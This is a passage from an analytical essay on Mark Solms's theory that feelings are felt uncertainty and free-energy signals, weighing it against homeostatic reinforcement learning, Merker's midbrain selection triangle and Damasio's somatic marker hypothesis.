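The theory explains the pleasure of drinking water when thirsty better than the pleasure of eating chocolate after a large lunch. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that people often eat chocolate because it tastes good, when they have no shortage of sugar. They explain that the brain receives signals that used to come with meeting a need and mistakenly infers that it is meeting one now, and they explain the appeal of cocaine the same way. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any pleasure without a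 need can count as a mistaken inference. People also enjoy chocolate when they know they are full, so the mistake would have to occur in a part of the brain that this knowledge doesn't reach.

If an action brings relief, the animal learns to repeat it. With enough repetition, the action moves into procedural memory, which stores skills such as riding a bicycle, and becomes like an instinct. Some learning reaches this stage almost at once, such as fear of a place where the animal was hurt, while attachment to a parent takes much longer. Solms thinks animals aim to make everything they do automatic but never succeed, because the world keeps changing, and that they suffer feelings to the extent that they fail.

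Simon's cyclist, who needs less emotion as riding becomes easier, fits this last step. Solms and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1950s in which a vertical line soon disappeared when researchers kept its image in exactly the same place on the eye. They take this as evidence that people stop experiencing whatever they can predict perfectly. However, the line could also have faded because cells in the eye and the visual system respond less and less to constant input. And chronic back pain can be very predictable without fading. Solms could answer that the pain lasts because nothing the person does corrects the error. That would mean predictability ends a feeling only when the learned response also works.

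### The way out of a room full of carbon dioxide

Solms's main example follows the same steps. A person is in a gas-filled room where breathing harder no longer helps, and they don't know which way to go.

Suppose the person's feeling of suffocation is 5 out of 10. A few steps to the left raise it to 7, so the person turns round. Some way to the right it falls to 6 and then to 4, so the person keeps going, finds a door and comes out into a corridor, where they have to choose between left and right again. The same feeling would have been just as useful in a mine or on a ship. If the person worked in the building and practised leaving it every month, they would eventually walk to the right exit while thinking about something else, and would have to pay attention again if they found that exit blocked.

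The real search would be messier because carbon dioxide takes several breaths to build up in the blood or clear from it, so the feeling at any moment partly reflects the air of a few seconds ago. A person who turned round each time the feeling got worse might turn away from the door, so they have to remember where they were when it began to improve. Solms assigns this task to the cortex, which holds the options in working memory while the animal chooses between them. He adds that thinking saves lives by letting a person try out an action without performing it.

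The way out may also lead through worse air, for example down a stairwell full of smoke. A person guided only by the feeling of suffocation would turn back at the top of the stairs. Solms has a partial answer, because he says feelings indicate where things are heading as well as how they are now. Someone who remembers that the stairs lead to the street may feel hopeful even as breathing gets harder. But then the person is guided by hope, which depends on a belief about the building, rather than by suffocation.

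The sense of suffocation responds mainly to carbon dioxide and much less to a lack of oxygen. In a room filling with nitrogen, people can breathe out carbon dioxide as usual, so they may collapse without feeling short of breath. No feeling of suffocation prompts them to leave, although their need for oxygen is just as urgent. This is decent evidence for the signal claim, but it doesn't help with the feeling claim, because people in the nitrogen lack both the alarm signal and the feeling.

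So far, a robot with a gas meter could do much the same as the person. Solms's theory also covers how far an animal should trust its signals. If the air is swirling, one easier breath means little and the person should keep to their course, but in still air it may be a good reason to turn. Solms calls this degree of trust "precision", and it is central to his mathematics.

### The equations for free energy and precision

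The equations begin with the error $e$, which is the difference between a sensation and a prediction:

$$e = \varphi(M) - \psi(Q)$$

Here $M$ is what the animal does and $\varphi(M)$ is the sensation that results. $Q$ is the brain's current picture of the body and the world, and $\psi(Q)$ is the sensation this picture predicts. For a bodily need, the prediction is the settling point, because Solms and Friston define a preferred state as one the system expects to be in. If the body's settling point is 37 °C and its temperature is 39 °C, the error is 2 °C.

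Free energy, $F$, combines the error with its precision, $\omega$:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e \cdot \omega \cdot e - \log \omega\right)$$

Precision is inverse variance, so a signal with a lot of random variation has low precision. Vision is usually more precise than hearing in daylight, but less precise at night. The first term, $e \cdot \omega \cdot e$, is the squared error multiplied by its precision. With this term alone, an animal could reduce its free energy to zero by setting the precision to zero and ignoring every error. The second term, $-\log \omega$ (using the natural logarithm), prevents this because it grows without limit as precision approaches zero.

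An animal can lower its free energy in three ways. It can act so that the sensation comes closer to the prediction, or revise its picture of the world so that the prediction comes closer to the sensation, or change the precision. Solms connects these with action, perception and affect respectively. The push on action is proportional to $\omega \cdot e$. Precision itself changes over time, $t$, at the rate

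$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\omega} - e^2\right)$$

which is the direction that lowers free energy. Precision stops changing when $1/\omega$ equals $e^2$, so it settles at $1/e^2$.

For example, an error of 2 and an error of 0.5 could each stay constant while precision adjusts from a starting value of 1.

| | Error of 2 | Error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which precision first changes | ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 | ½(1 − 0.25) = +0.375 |
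| Push on action at the start, ω·e | 2 | 0.5 |
| Precision once it has settled, 1/e² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Push on action once precision has settled, 1/e | 0.5 | 2 |
| Free energy once precision has settled | 1.19 | −0.19 |

The bottom row shows why Solms associates falling precision with feeling bad. Once precision has settled, the weighted squared error is 1 in both cases, so the difference in free energy comes entirely from precision. The larger error has lower precision and therefore higher free energy. One of the free energy values is negative, but only the difference between them matters here. Solms and Friston describe the same relationship when they say that expected free energy falls as the logarithm of precision rises.

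### Why the larger error ends up with the weaker push

At the start, the error of 2 has four times the effect of the error of 0.5. After precision has settled, it has only a quarter of the smaller error's effect. This makes sense for a faulty instrument, because a thermometer that is usually wrong by 2 degrees should get less weight than one that is usually wrong by half a degree.

For an urgent need it would be fatal. The longer and more severely someone suffocated, the less they would do about it.

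Solms avoids this result by giving bodily signals a special status. An animal can revise its beliefs about the outside world, but it cannot revise its expectation of having enough oxygen, which its biology fixes. Bodily errors therefore almost always take priority over external ones. According to the contents list of his talk *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms* (2022), he described the brain's predictions as arranged in rings "for progressive tolerance of uncertainty". The innermost predictions, about the body, tolerate the least uncertainty.

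If the body held the precision of the suffocation signal at 4, an error of 2 would have a strength of 8 and an error of 0.5 would have a strength of 2, which is the right order. Holding the precision fixed is also biologically reasonable, since animals that learned to ignore a lack of air would have left few descendants. But the priority of bodily signals is an extra assumption that is not in the equations. It is also hard to reconcile with Solms's claim that the adjustment of precision is affect. If the precision of the suffocation signal hardly changes, it is unclear what corresponds to the feeling of suffocation getting worse.

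The difficulty largely goes away if the alarm and the plan have separate precisions. The person in the room should go on trusting the alarm while losing confidence that the door is on the left. A fall in the plan's precision then helps, because it makes a plan that isn't working easier to abandon.

Solms's later papers move in this direction, though not very clearly. In 2018 he and Friston wrote that precision increases when things promise to turn out as expected, which would make high precision good. In the 2021 précis he says that losing confidence in a prediction means gaining confidence in the error signal, and that this is bad. Both statements make sense if the first is about confidence in the plan and the second about confidence in the error signal, but the equations use a single symbol for both. By 2026, Solms and colleagues identify affect with changes in the system's confidence that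 it is likely to survive, and most of what they say about confidence concerns plans of action.

Computer simulations suggest that it is useful for an agent to track its confidence in its plans. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes a two-level program in which positive valence means the program has grown more confident in its plans after seeing the latest results. Negative valence and unexpected observations both make its forecasts influence its next action less. This improved its performance in a reversal learning task, where the choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, report a similar result from a model by Hesp and colleagues. In a T-shaped maze, positive valence made the simulated agent take more risks. After the experimenters moved the reward,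 valence turned negative and the agent explored more cautiously.

These simulations support the part of Solms's theory in which a signal of success or failure helps an animal change course. They don't show that the signal has to come from a bodily need. They also test only a limited kind of uncertainty. A maze with two arms, like Ellsberg's urn, offers known options with unknown odds, whereas someone in a burning building may not know what the options are.

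### Is feeling bad the same as being uncertain?

Solms sums up his theory as "felt uncertainty". He says moving away from a settling point is unpleasant because it increases uncertainty, and moving back is pleasant because it reduces it. But moving away from a settling point is not obviously the same as becoming more uncertain.

People can feel bad without being uncertain, and they can feel good because of a surprise. Someone locked in a cold store who knows that nobody will open the door until morning can predict quite accurately how cold they will get, but still feels terrible. A hungry walker, lost in the hills, who unexpectedly finds an open hut with food on the table is delighted.

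Solms and Friston can reply that they measure free energy against preferred states, which the body "expects" in a special sense. A body temperature of 33 °C is surprising in this sense even if the person predicted it, because a living human body is rarely that cold. The hut is a surprising feature of the landscape, but the food brings the walker's body closer to its preferred states. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, also replace desired states with expected ones, pointing out that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would soon die.

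The reply explains the cold store, but it needs a further assumption to explain the hut. Finding the hut raises the error in the walker's picture of the hills and lowers the error in the state of the body, so the total error could rise or fall. Joffily and Coricelli calculate valence separately at each level of the brain's model, so one event can be good at one level and bad at another. To explain why the walker is simply delighted, Solms has to give the body more weight, which is the same special status he gives bodily signals in an emergency.

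The larger problem is that "expect" now has two meanings. The person in the cold store predicts a temperature of 33 °C and, in the special sense, expects 37 °C. In the equations, a steady error of −4 degrees has a square of 16, so precision settles at 1/16. An error that jumps unpredictably between −4 and +4 has the same square and gives the same precision, although in ordinary language only the second temperature is uncertain. If the brain could lower the 37 °C expectation to 33 °C, the error would vanish and the person would be at ease while freezing to death, so Solms and Friston insist that the settling point must stay where it is.

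So the claim that feeling bad is rising uncertainty still holds, but largely because "uncertainty" now includes being far from the settling point. This broader definition matters for the claim about flexible decisions, because Solms and colleagues say that animals feel only the needs they have prioritized, which are the ones they are uncertain about meeting. Someone watching soup heat up on the stove knows what they need, where it is and when it will be ready, but they still feel hungry. If "uncertain" had its ordinary meaning, their hunger should have stopped. Under the broader definition, every unmet need is uncertain, so uncertainty can't explain why an animal feels some needs and not others.

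The idea that feelings are error signals doesn't depend on a link to uncertainty. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) lists several theories in which valence depends on whether things are getting better or worse. One of them, Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning, defines reward as a reduction in the distance to a set point. That would be enough to get the person out of the room full of carbon dioxide. Solms's further claim, that feelings exist for unfamiliar situations, does rely on a link to uncertainty in its ordinary sense. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of several theories, describes the function of feeling in Solms's account as homeostatic control in unpredicted contexts. Evidence that animals feel bad when a need grows doesn't show that they feel bad because the situation is new.

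### Steady misery and neutral uncertainty

Joffily and Coricelli's version of the theory is more exact than Solms's, so it is easier to see where it might go wrong. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. When free energy is falling, the agent feels hope if the fall is speeding up and happiness if it is slowing down. When free energy is rising, the agent feels fear if the rise is speeding up and unhappiness if it is slowing down. The agent feels relief when free energy changes from rising to falling, and disappointment when it changes from falling to rising.

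Valence also affects how fast the agent in their model learns. When valence is negative, the world has probably changed, so the agent should learn faster and rely less on old information. When it is positive, the agent can learn slowly. Pattisapu and colleagues report that agents that used valence in this way were better at estimating the regularities of a more changeable world than agents that calculated directly how changeable the world was. The simulation illustrates how a single signal of "better" or "worse" could replace a harder calculation, and it ran without any assumption that the program felt something.

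But in this model, valence is neutral whenever free energy is constant, even if it is high. By this account, someone whose temperature had settled at 33 °C would feel neither good nor bad. Solms's wording allows a different answer. He usually speaks of moving away and moving back, which are changes, but he and Friston also say that affect registers a continuing need, which is a level.

One possible fix is to compare the rate of improvement with the rate the animal expected, as some of the theories listed in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* do. A steady chill would then feel bad because the animal expected to start warming up. *How mood tunes prediction* makes the related suggestion that when people say how their day is going, their answer reflects how they expect free energy to change. But if feelings depend on comparing actual improvement with expected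 improvement, misery should lift once a person stops expecting any. That may sometimes be true of disappointment, but it is hard to believe about being cold.

Pattisapu and colleagues disagree with Solms more directly. In their model, uncertainty is arousal, meaning how alert or worked up the agent is, and it is neither good nor bad. Valence is a separate quantity:

$$\text{valence} = \text{utility} - \text{expected utility}$$

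Utility here is the logarithm of how strongly the agent prefers what it observes. Suppose someone has lost a wallet, and their preference is 0.9 for finding it and 0.1 for not finding it. If they find it in a drawer that they thought had a 10 per cent chance of containing it, valence is about +1.98. If they had been 90 per cent sure, valence is only about +0.22. The less expected find therefore has the higher valence, with "expected" used in its ordinary sense.

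The researchers simulated an agent looking for an object in a set of connected locations. The agent began with no idea where the object was, in a state they label "alert", meaning uncertain but not unpleasant. An agent that confidently went to the wrong place became "angry", then relaxed when it found the object. If the object was missing but the agent was sure it was in one of the locations, its state swung between anger and depression. An agent that had allowed that the object might be missing calmed down. The labels come from a standard chart of emotions, and nobody compared the results with what people feel during such a search. Still, the alert state is plausible, since many people choose it when they start a crossword or a detective story.

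Solms can explain the crossword through SEEKING, which he considers the default state of an animal with no more pressing need. SEEKING makes animals approach uncertainty to resolve it in advance. This is reasonable, but it means that uncertainty can feel interesting as well as unpleasant, so uncertainty alone does not determine valence.

Pattisapu and colleagues' formula also has trouble with the cold store. If the agent is sure that something bad will happen and it does, utility equals expected utility, so valence is zero. In Solms's theory, the foreseen disaster is still bad because the settling point never moves. This is an advantage of his theory over theirs, and it comes from homeostasis rather than uncertainty.

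### Published criticism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is a fairly sympathetic critic, because he also thinks that feelings and the regulation of the body are central to consciousness. Seth (2021) reviewed Solms's book *The Hidden Spring* under the same title. He praised its main message but found its account of free energy "distractingly murky" and doubted that consciousness arises in the brainstem. In a longer version on his blog NeuroBanter, *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (2021), he also objects to the mechanism itself, because researchers usually connect the adjustment of precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness.

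Solms and Friston had already accepted in 2018 that precision is connected with attention. They discuss experiments in which people looked at a striped pattern and then saw its afterimage. Paying attention to the pattern made the afterimage fade sooner, while consciously seeing the pattern made it last longer. If attention and consciousness were both just high precision, they should have had the same effect. Solms and Friston answer that precision exists at every level of the brain's model. In their account, attention raises the precision of incoming evidence at the lower levels, whereas consciously seeing something involves confident beliefs at the higher ones.

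This answer fits the experiments, but it would have fit almost any result, because a theorist can assume higher precision at one level and lower precision at another. It also does not explain why precision should come with a feeling. Solms and Friston say that every neuron that signals a prediction error has its own precision, and that in large parts of the nervous system, which run automatically, precision is fixed in advance. They think precision comes with feeling when it varies and concerns the animal's own survival, but both could be true of a system that feels nothing.

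The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed Solms's précis with several commentaries on the book. One of them, *Consciousness and Felt Uncertainty* (2021), uses Solms's phrase in its title. Another was by Thomas Nagel, whose definition of consciousness Solms uses. Solms and colleagues quote a later essay in which Nagel credits Solms with "a persuasive case" that the core of consciousness is affect. Nagel's remark supports starting with feelings instead of vision, but it leaves open whether a feeling is a change in precision.

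## How competing needs are ranked when only one action is possible

A zebra at a waterhole may be thirsty, hungry, tired and afraid of lions. It can drink, graze, lie down or run, but only one at a time, and it should not always act on its strongest need. It can drink while the lions are asleep on the far bank, but if one stands up, the zebra should leave, however thirsty it is. The ranking can also change over time. Solms points out that hunger may outrank fatigue up to a point, after which fatigue outranks hunger.

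The person in the room full of carbon dioxide had one urgent need and had to find out how to meet it. An animal with several needs also has to decide which error signal to act on. Solms thinks this is why thirst, fear and sleepiness feel different, rather than all just feeling bad.

### The selection triangle

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, divides the problem into three decisions: which need to serve, which object to approach or avoid, and which movement to make. A brain that made each decision separately would often choose badly. A running fox may do better to chase the small vole ahead of it than the fat rabbit behind it, and a tired fox may do better to chase neither. Merker therefore expects the brain to have a place where the three decisions can constrain one another. He calls this arrangement the selection triangle and locates it in the roof of the midbrain.

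Each corner of the triangle corresponds to a different midbrain structure. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain roof, deals with targets. Its layers contain stacked maps of the surrounding space for sight, hearing and touch. The periaqueductal grey lies just beneath and exchanges connections with the colliculus's deeper layers. It supplies information about the animal's needs, which it receives largely from the hypothalamus. The substantia nigra supplies information about possible movements. Solms adopts this scheme and says that all of an animal's needs converge on the periaqueductal grey, which ranks them against the opportunities mapped in the colliculus.

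Merker looks to the brainstem partly because no nerve controlling the muscles starts above the midbrain. Everything the cortex contributes to behaviour therefore has to pass through a narrow stretch of brainstem. That alone doesn't show that the brainstem makes the decision, because it could be passing on decisions made in the cortex.

There is better evidence that the colliculus helps to select targets. In 1966, Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one side of a cat's cortex, and the cat stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of its view. When he then removed the colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cat began turning towards moving objects in that half again, though it still could not tell visual patterns apart there. The first operation had evidently upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. Monkeys with damage to the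 colliculus can still look at a target, but they are unusually hard to distract. *Seeing without a Scene* illustrates the role of the colliculus with a driver who is about to turn right but looks left on glimpsing a car running a red light, because the sudden threat outweighs the current goal.

These findings are mainly about where an animal looks. Merker infers the role of the periaqueductal grey from its connections and from the emotional behaviour it controls, and presents the complete triangle as a proposal. Some of the ranking may happen earlier, since he also describes the hypothalamus as critical for coordinating foraging, defence, sex and parental care. *Integration of Descending Command Systems for the Generation of Context-Specific Locomotor Behaviors* attributes the choice between approach and avoidance jointly to the colliculus, the limbic structures that convey internal states,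 and the basal ganglia, which help to select movements. Silencing the periaqueductal grey in a rat that is both thirsty and frightened would directly test Solms's version. If this area does the ranking, the rat should choose badly between water and safety, not just lose the ability to freeze.

Merker also believes that the triangle is the core of conscious experience. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls this "a distinctly minority view" in research on human consciousness, though one that the evidence does not exclude. Collerton and Perry (2007) thought the idea deserved serious consideration but objected that Merker defines consciousness so broadly that nearly every animal with a brain must have it.

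Merker later changed his position. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, Merker (2013) suggests that sensory awareness may arise in the dorsal pulvinar, a part of the thalamus between the cortex and the colliculus. The colliculus still controls gaze in this version, but the conscious picture of the world forms higher up. Solms continues to cite the 2007 version.

### Why a plain sum of needs fails

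Solms and colleagues argue that an animal cannot rank its needs by adding them up. Suppose someone in a burning building is at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If these were amounts of the same thing, the person's total need would be 16 out of 20. The person could reduce that total by avoiding the flames and ignoring the need for air, and would then suffocate. Solms makes the same point with fear at 5 out of 10 and sleepiness at 9 out of 10, where going to sleep would remove most of the total even with a predator nearby. He concludes that needs must differ in kind, as height differs from weight.

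Suppose the person in the building can take one of two corridors. Option A is cool but has no better air, and option B is warmer but has some fresh air.

| | Now | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 8 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Suffocation | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Plain sum | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Sum of squares | 128 | 68 | 60.5 |

Lower totals are better. A plain sum favors option A, in which the person may well suffocate, so Solms is right about plain sums. But if the brain squared each deficit before adding, option B would have the lower total, because squaring gives large deficits extra weight. Ranking options by a single number can therefore still give priority to a neglected need.

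Squaring doesn't always penalise a dangerous need enough. If a suffocation level of 9 were fatal, the sum of squares would still rank ending at 0 and 9 (a total of 81) above ending at 6.5 and 6.5 (84.5). Fourth powers would reverse that ranking, with totals of 6,561 and about 3,570. A formula could also make the penalty grow without limit as a need approaches its fatal level. The right formula depends on the body, but each of these still produces a single number.

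Solms and colleagues also object that a single total leaves out context. In their example, a listener's bladder fills during a long lecture, but the listener feels the need to urinate only at the end, when they can act on it, unless the need becomes acute sooner.

A sum of squares can reproduce this if it includes the other effects of each action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener's bladder is at 6 and walking out during the talk would cause 7 of embarrassment. Staying gives a total of 36 and leaving gives 49, so the listener stays. When the talk ends, leaving causes no embarrassment, so the listener goes. If the bladder reaches 8 during the talk, staying gives 64, so the listener should walk out. The ranking can therefore change with circumstances while the rule stays the same.

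In a footnote, Solms and colleagues accept that an agent must finally choose between plans by a single criterion. In their framework this is expected free energy, the free energy that the agent predicts each plan will lead to. They require only that the calculation keep the needs distinct and ensure that the agent meets each one. The sum of squares also keeps the needs distinct, because it squares each deficit before adding them. The argument therefore supports only the claim that the brain must keep a separate record of each need, which is probably true.

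Any such formula faces a harder problem, because the person may not know what the two corridors are like. Solms allows that a sufficiently complicated set of rules could rank an animal's needs in every predictable situation, but he says that when the animal cannot predict the consequences, its feelings guide the choice. But an animal could also learn the consequences by trial and error, as long as it has a reward to learn from.

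### Reward as a fall in distance

The learning rule in the first section took the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the animal's needs. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space, with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature. The setpoint, which is their term for the settling point, is another point in the same space. "Drive" is a measure of the distance between the two:

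$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

Here $H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the level of quantity $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its setpoint. The numbers $m$ and $n$ determine how much large deficits count. The reward is the amount by which drive falls:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Drive is the sum of the deficits if $m$ and $n$ are both 1, and the straight-line distance if both are 2. In the burning building, this distance starts at 11.3. Option A reduces it to 8.2 and option B to 7.8, so the rewards are about 3.1 and 3.5. Someone learning from these rewards would come to prefer option B.

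Measuring need as the straight-line distance from an animal's ideal state also makes needs compete. If an animal has no other need, a meal that reduces its hunger from 4 to 2 is worth 2. If it also has a thirst of 8, the same meal is worth only about 0.7, while a drink that reduces its thirst from 8 to 6 is worth about 1.7. The animal should therefore drink first. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases, including hunger that suppresses sexual behaviour and calcium deficiency that reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

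They proved that an animal maximising this reward also keeps its total deviation from the setpoint as small as possible, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, drifting 9 units away from the setpoint and coming back would give a reward of −9 and then +9, so the animal would have no reason to prefer staying put, even though the detour might kill it.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint with no information about which states were dangerous. It never went more than 40 units away in a million trials. Each harmful step brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that step from the same state. The agent could only move up or down, so the simulation provides little evidence about situations where the options are unknown.

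One experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss seems at first to contradict their theory. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, although this also satisfied their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin explain that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a drink will reduce the need, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Their simulated agents used such an estimate and showed the same pattern of learning, again without any assumption that the reward was felt.

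*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the theory to brain recordings to explain why dopamine responses to salt depend on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

### One learner or several?

Keramati and Gutkin combine the needs before learning begins, so their agent learns from one reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested whether an agent with a separate learner for each need would do better.

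The simulated agents lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent could see only the nine squares around it and its four internal levels. These levels started at 0.5, well below the setpoint of 5, and fell slightly with every step. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves ran down.

The researchers compared two neural network designs, each with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. The first had a single learner with one combined reward. The second had four learners, or modules, which received the same information but were each rewarded for only one need. Each module scored every possible move, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score. In both designs, the researchers gave future rewards the weight that suited the single learner best.

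The modular agents needed much less random exploration. Programmers usually make a new agent move at random at first so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre habit. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner improved with longer periods, but with only 1 step the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners. The researchers suggest that each module explores while another is in control. For example, when thirst leads the agent to water, the hunger module also learns what food is there.

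In another test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life, so the agent could no longer meet that need. The modular agent kept the other three levels close to their setpoints, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The single learner's reward formula may explain part of this failure. With the paper's settings ($n = 4$, $m = 2$), moving a level from 2 units to 1 unit from its setpoint earns a reward of 3 if the other needs are met. If another level is stuck 15 units from its setpoint, the same improvement earns the single learner only about 0.03, while the corresponding module in the other agent still earns 3. The four modules' rewards add up to the fall in the sum of squared deficits, so a single learner with that sum as its drive would not have had the same handicap. Comparing the modular agent with such a learner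 would show how much of the modular agent's advantage comes from having separate modules.

Dulberg's group later tested modular agents in more environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The agents again explored without special instructions. They also coped better with changes in their surroundings and continued to do well as the number of needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, treats this work as an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's framework that may make learning more efficient in complex environments.

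Separate learners are not always necessary. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single learner, guided by its internal state, that explored an unfamiliar environment and learned where to find two resources. But two needs are an easy case, and separate learners should have a greater advantage when there are more needs.

Learning about each need separately also helps an animal adapt when its needs change. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues) proposes that a circuit in the basal ganglia learns where different types of reward are available, then combines what it has learned according to the state of the body. Suppose one valley offers 5 units of food and 1 of water, and another offers 1 of food and 5 of water. An animal that had stored only how rewarding each valley was when it was hungry would go to the wrong one when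 it became thirsty. With separate records for food and water, it could switch at once. This flexibility is good evidence for keeping needs separate, the part of Solms's argument that the arithmetic did not refute.

### From separate needs to felt qualities

Solms and colleagues suggest that the separateness of needs "might well be the evolutionary basis of qualia", the felt qualities of experience. They reason that different categories of need differ qualitatively, as feelings do.

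This argument uses "qualitative" in two senses, one for differences in kind and the other for how something feels. Height and weight differ in kind, since centimetres can't be added to kilograms, but that difference need not involve experience. The modules in Dulberg's agents kept different needs apart, as a machine's water and fuel gauges do, which is no reason to think that the agents felt anything. Keeping needs separate can explain why thirst and hunger would feel different if an animal felt them, but not why the animal feels them at all.

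Solms and colleagues define a feeling as a state that is good or bad for the animal, differs in kind from its other needs, and takes priority over needs that it does not feel. They add that the animal must infer its needs from limited evidence, whereas Dulberg's agents read their internal levels directly. Making those readings unreliable would remove that difference, but it is hard to see why it would make the agents feel something. The artificial agent that Solms's team is building raises the same question in more detail.

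Their other argument adapts an old puzzle about colour. If one person's experience of red were like another's experience of green, and always had been, neither might ever find out. Solms and colleagues reply that feelings are different, because someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would make fatal choices. They concede in a footnote that this shows only what a feeling must be like if it is conscious. The argument also works less well for differences between needs. Someone who had always experienced a lack of water the way other people experience hunger, and had always responded by drinking, would survive perfectly well. So even if usefulness could explain why suffocation feels bad, it would not explain why thirst feels the way it does rather than the way hunger does.

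It is also unclear whether feelings do the ranking in Solms's theory. Solms wrote in 2019 that feeling enables animals to prioritise their needs, but in the same paper he describes the midbrain ranking the needs first, with feelings of hunger or thirst following. In his 2021 précis, the animal feels the need that ranks highest, and a frightened person may urinate without thinking about it. If the ranking comes first, the brain can weigh a full bladder against a predator without the person feeling the bladder, and feeling would play no part in that context-sensitive comparison. Feeling could still help with the next decision, such as which way to run.

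A hiker can feel cold, hungry and tired at the same time while acting on only one of these needs. Solms says that an animal cannot feel all its needs at once because it cannot act on them all at once, but the hiker's case suggests that a limit on action need not restrict feeling in this way. Merker's account fits the hiker better because it lets several feelings influence the next action. Merker still has to explain why bringing needs, targets and movements together requires experience. Engineers have worked on how robots should choose between competing needs since the 1980s, under the name of action selection.

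## Decisions after damage to emotion-related brain areas

A patient whom Damasio called Elliot lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. His scores on intelligence tests stayed normal or better. He got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice when the sorting rule changes. He also solved social problems that researchers described to him about as well as healthy people did. But he could no longer run his own life. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, report that he could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities.

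Elliot and similar patients had also become less emotional. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes an experiment that measured people's skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, as they looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain reacted to the disturbing pictures. Patients with ventromedial damage did not, although they reacted normally to loud noises, so their sweat glands evidently worked. The meaning of a picture evidently no longer triggered the response.

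Damasio concluded that Elliot's loss of emotion explained his bad decisions. If he was right, Elliot's case is good evidence for the signal claim, because Elliot kept his knowledge and reasoning but lost many of his emotional reactions. But the injury may instead have impaired his emotions and his decision-making separately.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a woman lost her savings in a business with a charming but careless partner, and years later a similar man asks her to invest in his restaurant.

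When she lost the money, her body reacted, perhaps with a racing heart and a knot in the stomach. In Damasio's account, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that kind of reaction, but not the reaction itself, since the body can produce it again. When the new offer comes, she remembers the relevant facts, and almost simultaneously the link activates areas such as the amygdala, which recreate the reaction. This marks the imagined investment as bad. She may reject it immediately or consider it more warily, and either way she has fewer options left to reason about.

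The reaction can influence her in two ways. In what Damasio calls the body loop, her heart and stomach change, and the parts of her brain that sense the body register the change. In the "as if" loop, the prefrontal cortex makes those parts behave as though her body had changed. Damasio thinks people may use the "as if" loop more often.

Neither loop has to be conscious. If the woman attends to the reaction, she has a feeling, such as dread. If she doesn't, it may still push her away from the offer, for instance by altering the release of dopamine. Damasio writes that "a number of our daily decisions undoubtedly proceed without feelings". His hypothesis is therefore a version of the signal claim. Using it to support the feeling claim requires separate evidence that a marker works only, or much better, when the person feels it.

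Markers also depend on experience with similar situations, so they should help less in unfamiliar ones, which matter most to Solms. Someone who has never been in a room full of carbon dioxide has no stored link between corridors and suffocation. The example of visiting a grieving friend fits Damasio's account better, since most adults have learned something from awkward conversations.

### Four decks of cards

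Elliot's difficulties were obvious in everyday life, but no laboratory test detected them until *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the schedule of penalties or that the game will end after 100 cards.

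| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who could see this table would always choose C or D, but choosing well during the game is much harder. The researchers asked some healthy people with excellent memories to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they could not give the net result of each deck.

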